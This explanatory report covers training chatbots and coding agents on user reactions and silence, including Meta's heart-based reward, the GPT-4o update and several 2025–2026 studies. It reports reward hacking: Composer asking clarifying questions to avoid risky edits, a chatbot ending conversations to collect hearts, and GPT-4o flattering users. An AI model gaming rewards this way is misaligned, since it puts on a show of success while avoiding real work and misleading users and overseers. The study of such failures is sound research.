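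In a second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A reward of zero for doing nothing works well in Tab, where making no suggestion is often right, but it let Composer avoid difficult work.

Both cases show that dropping silent examples during RL is risky. With a fixed log, the developer decides which examples to drop, but a policy that keeps learning can change how often its outputs get no reaction and are dropped. For instance, if annoyed users are the most likely to rate an answer, a chat assistant could avoid negative rewards by giving bland answers that nobody rates.

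### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Meta's chatbot is the clearest published example of a chat system trained with silence as a negative label. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million conversations, of which 100,000 ended in a message that received a heart reaction. They labeled the other 900,000 as 0. If people liked 40% of the messages that got no heart, about 360,000 of those labels were wrong.

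Because hearts are rare in the product, the team included far more of them in the training data. This raised the odds of a heart by a factor of 111, from 1 to 999 to 1 to 9. With enough data, a reward model trained on this mixture overestimates the odds for every message by that same factor, so the ranking of messages does not change. The extra hearts make training easier but do not correct for people reacting more readily to some messages than to others.

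The team then trained three versions of a chatbot. Training used the same weights for all three on a helpfulness reward (0.7) and a safety reward (0.3), but different weights on the predicted chance of a heart. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The helpfulness score in this table comes from a separate reward model trained on expert judgements.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
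|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The higher weight increased hearts by 28%, from 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The test could not show whether people liked the other 998,720 messages more or less than before. The 16% fall in the helpfulness score suggests some got worse. A survey of users who left no heart would have checked this more directly.

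The drift towards farewells came from the training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the reward model gave farewells high scores. The version with the highest weight began ending conversations unprompted. In one case it answered a user's gibberish with a goodbye several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

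This matches the example of friendly and plain replies, where training favors the style that draws more reactions even if people like it less. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, the kinds of conversation that already attracted them. The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward.

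Hearts carry some information about satisfaction. Among new users, those whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, after controlling for how much they had used it at first. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. This shows that the model can predict reactions, but not that it can predict what silent users think.

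### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

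OpenAI does not report how it treated answers without a rating, such as whether it left them out or counted them as neutral, so the episode is not evidence for or against any treatment of silence. The episode can't be attributed to ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

The episode does show that user reactions can distort the testing of a model as well as its training. OpenAI's live tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because users seemed to like it. A test that depends on the same kind of reaction as the reward is unlikely to catch the reward's errors.

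### Learning from the user's next message

Users who never press a feedback button may still show approval or disapproval in their next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in conversations from WildChat and another collection, LMSYS. They counted rephrased questions and requests for clarification as negative feedback, which probably explains part of the difference. The amount of silence in a chat log therefore depends on what the developer counts as a reaction.

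Liu and colleagues also found that praise can be a poor guide. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model for complying. When the team trained models on praise and complaints with KTO, the results were mixed.

They then asked a stronger model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, and trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. With WildChat data, showing the complaint to the stronger model raised one small model's score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on longer, harder questions from 28.0 to 23.4. Before training, the small model had scored 26.0 on the harder questions.

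Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is at fault. On real conversations, a large model fixed 70% of problems without seeing the user's complaint and 89% when it saw it. A small model fixed 26% without the complaint and 53% with it. In cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a language-model judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

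Liu and colleagues' tests relied on automatic judges, but human checks agreed only weakly with the judges' verdicts on whether a real problem had been fixed. This is a serious objection to the tests. Agreement was much better on answers in which the team had planted errors, and complaints also helped both models on those answers. The tests cover single revisions, so they don't establish that training on complaints improves later answers.

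Peng and colleagues left most neutral messages out of their reward model's training data, but counted about 12,000 as positive because they closely resembled a nearby message in which the user had shown approval. In one of the few published comparisons of ways to treat silence, leaving these messages out too lowered the reward model's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% on chat and from 75.6% to 73.6% on mathematics. Guessing carefully about some silent cases may therefore work slightly better than ignoring them all.

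A much smaller correction had a larger effect. The team found 572 cases out of 186,000 in which users had complained about a proper refusal. Without this correction, accuracy at preferring refusals when requests were unsafe fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, although accuracy at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on a user's next message without classifying it as good or bad. The method calculates the probability the model gives each word of its answer, first with the original prompt and then with the user's next message added. Training makes a word more likely if the message raised its probability and less likely if the message lowered it. For example, if someone asks for "yes" or "no" and then complains about a longer answer, the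 extra words become less likely.

An unrelated next message barely changes these probabilities, so the method learns almost nothing from it. It also learns nothing from the last answer in a conversation, which has no next message. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the main dataset had only one answer, so they dropped out. Since satisfied users often leave without replying, the missing answers probably include many good ones.

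Even so, training on the rest raised Qwen3-8B's score on a general chat benchmark from 49.3% to 51.9%. On a random sample of conversations, the gain was smaller (to 50.7%), and performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also reports gains from users' messages. Both gains came from fixed sets of real conversations, so they don't show what happens when a chatbot keeps learning from real users' reactions to its latest version.

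Kleine Buening and colleagues tested such a loop with simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who preferred short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, the model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. The user replied in every exchange, so the test did not cover silence.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated a longer loop in which users sometimes said nothing. A small shopping assistant trained each night on the attempts that a separate model classified as approved by the user. Attempts that got no response were left out of training. One version of the separate model counted polite thanks as approval when users had given up, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes for two weeks, but then declined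 as clear verdicts became too scarce.

Kongsilp also tested customer-service tasks in which customers could not see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for.
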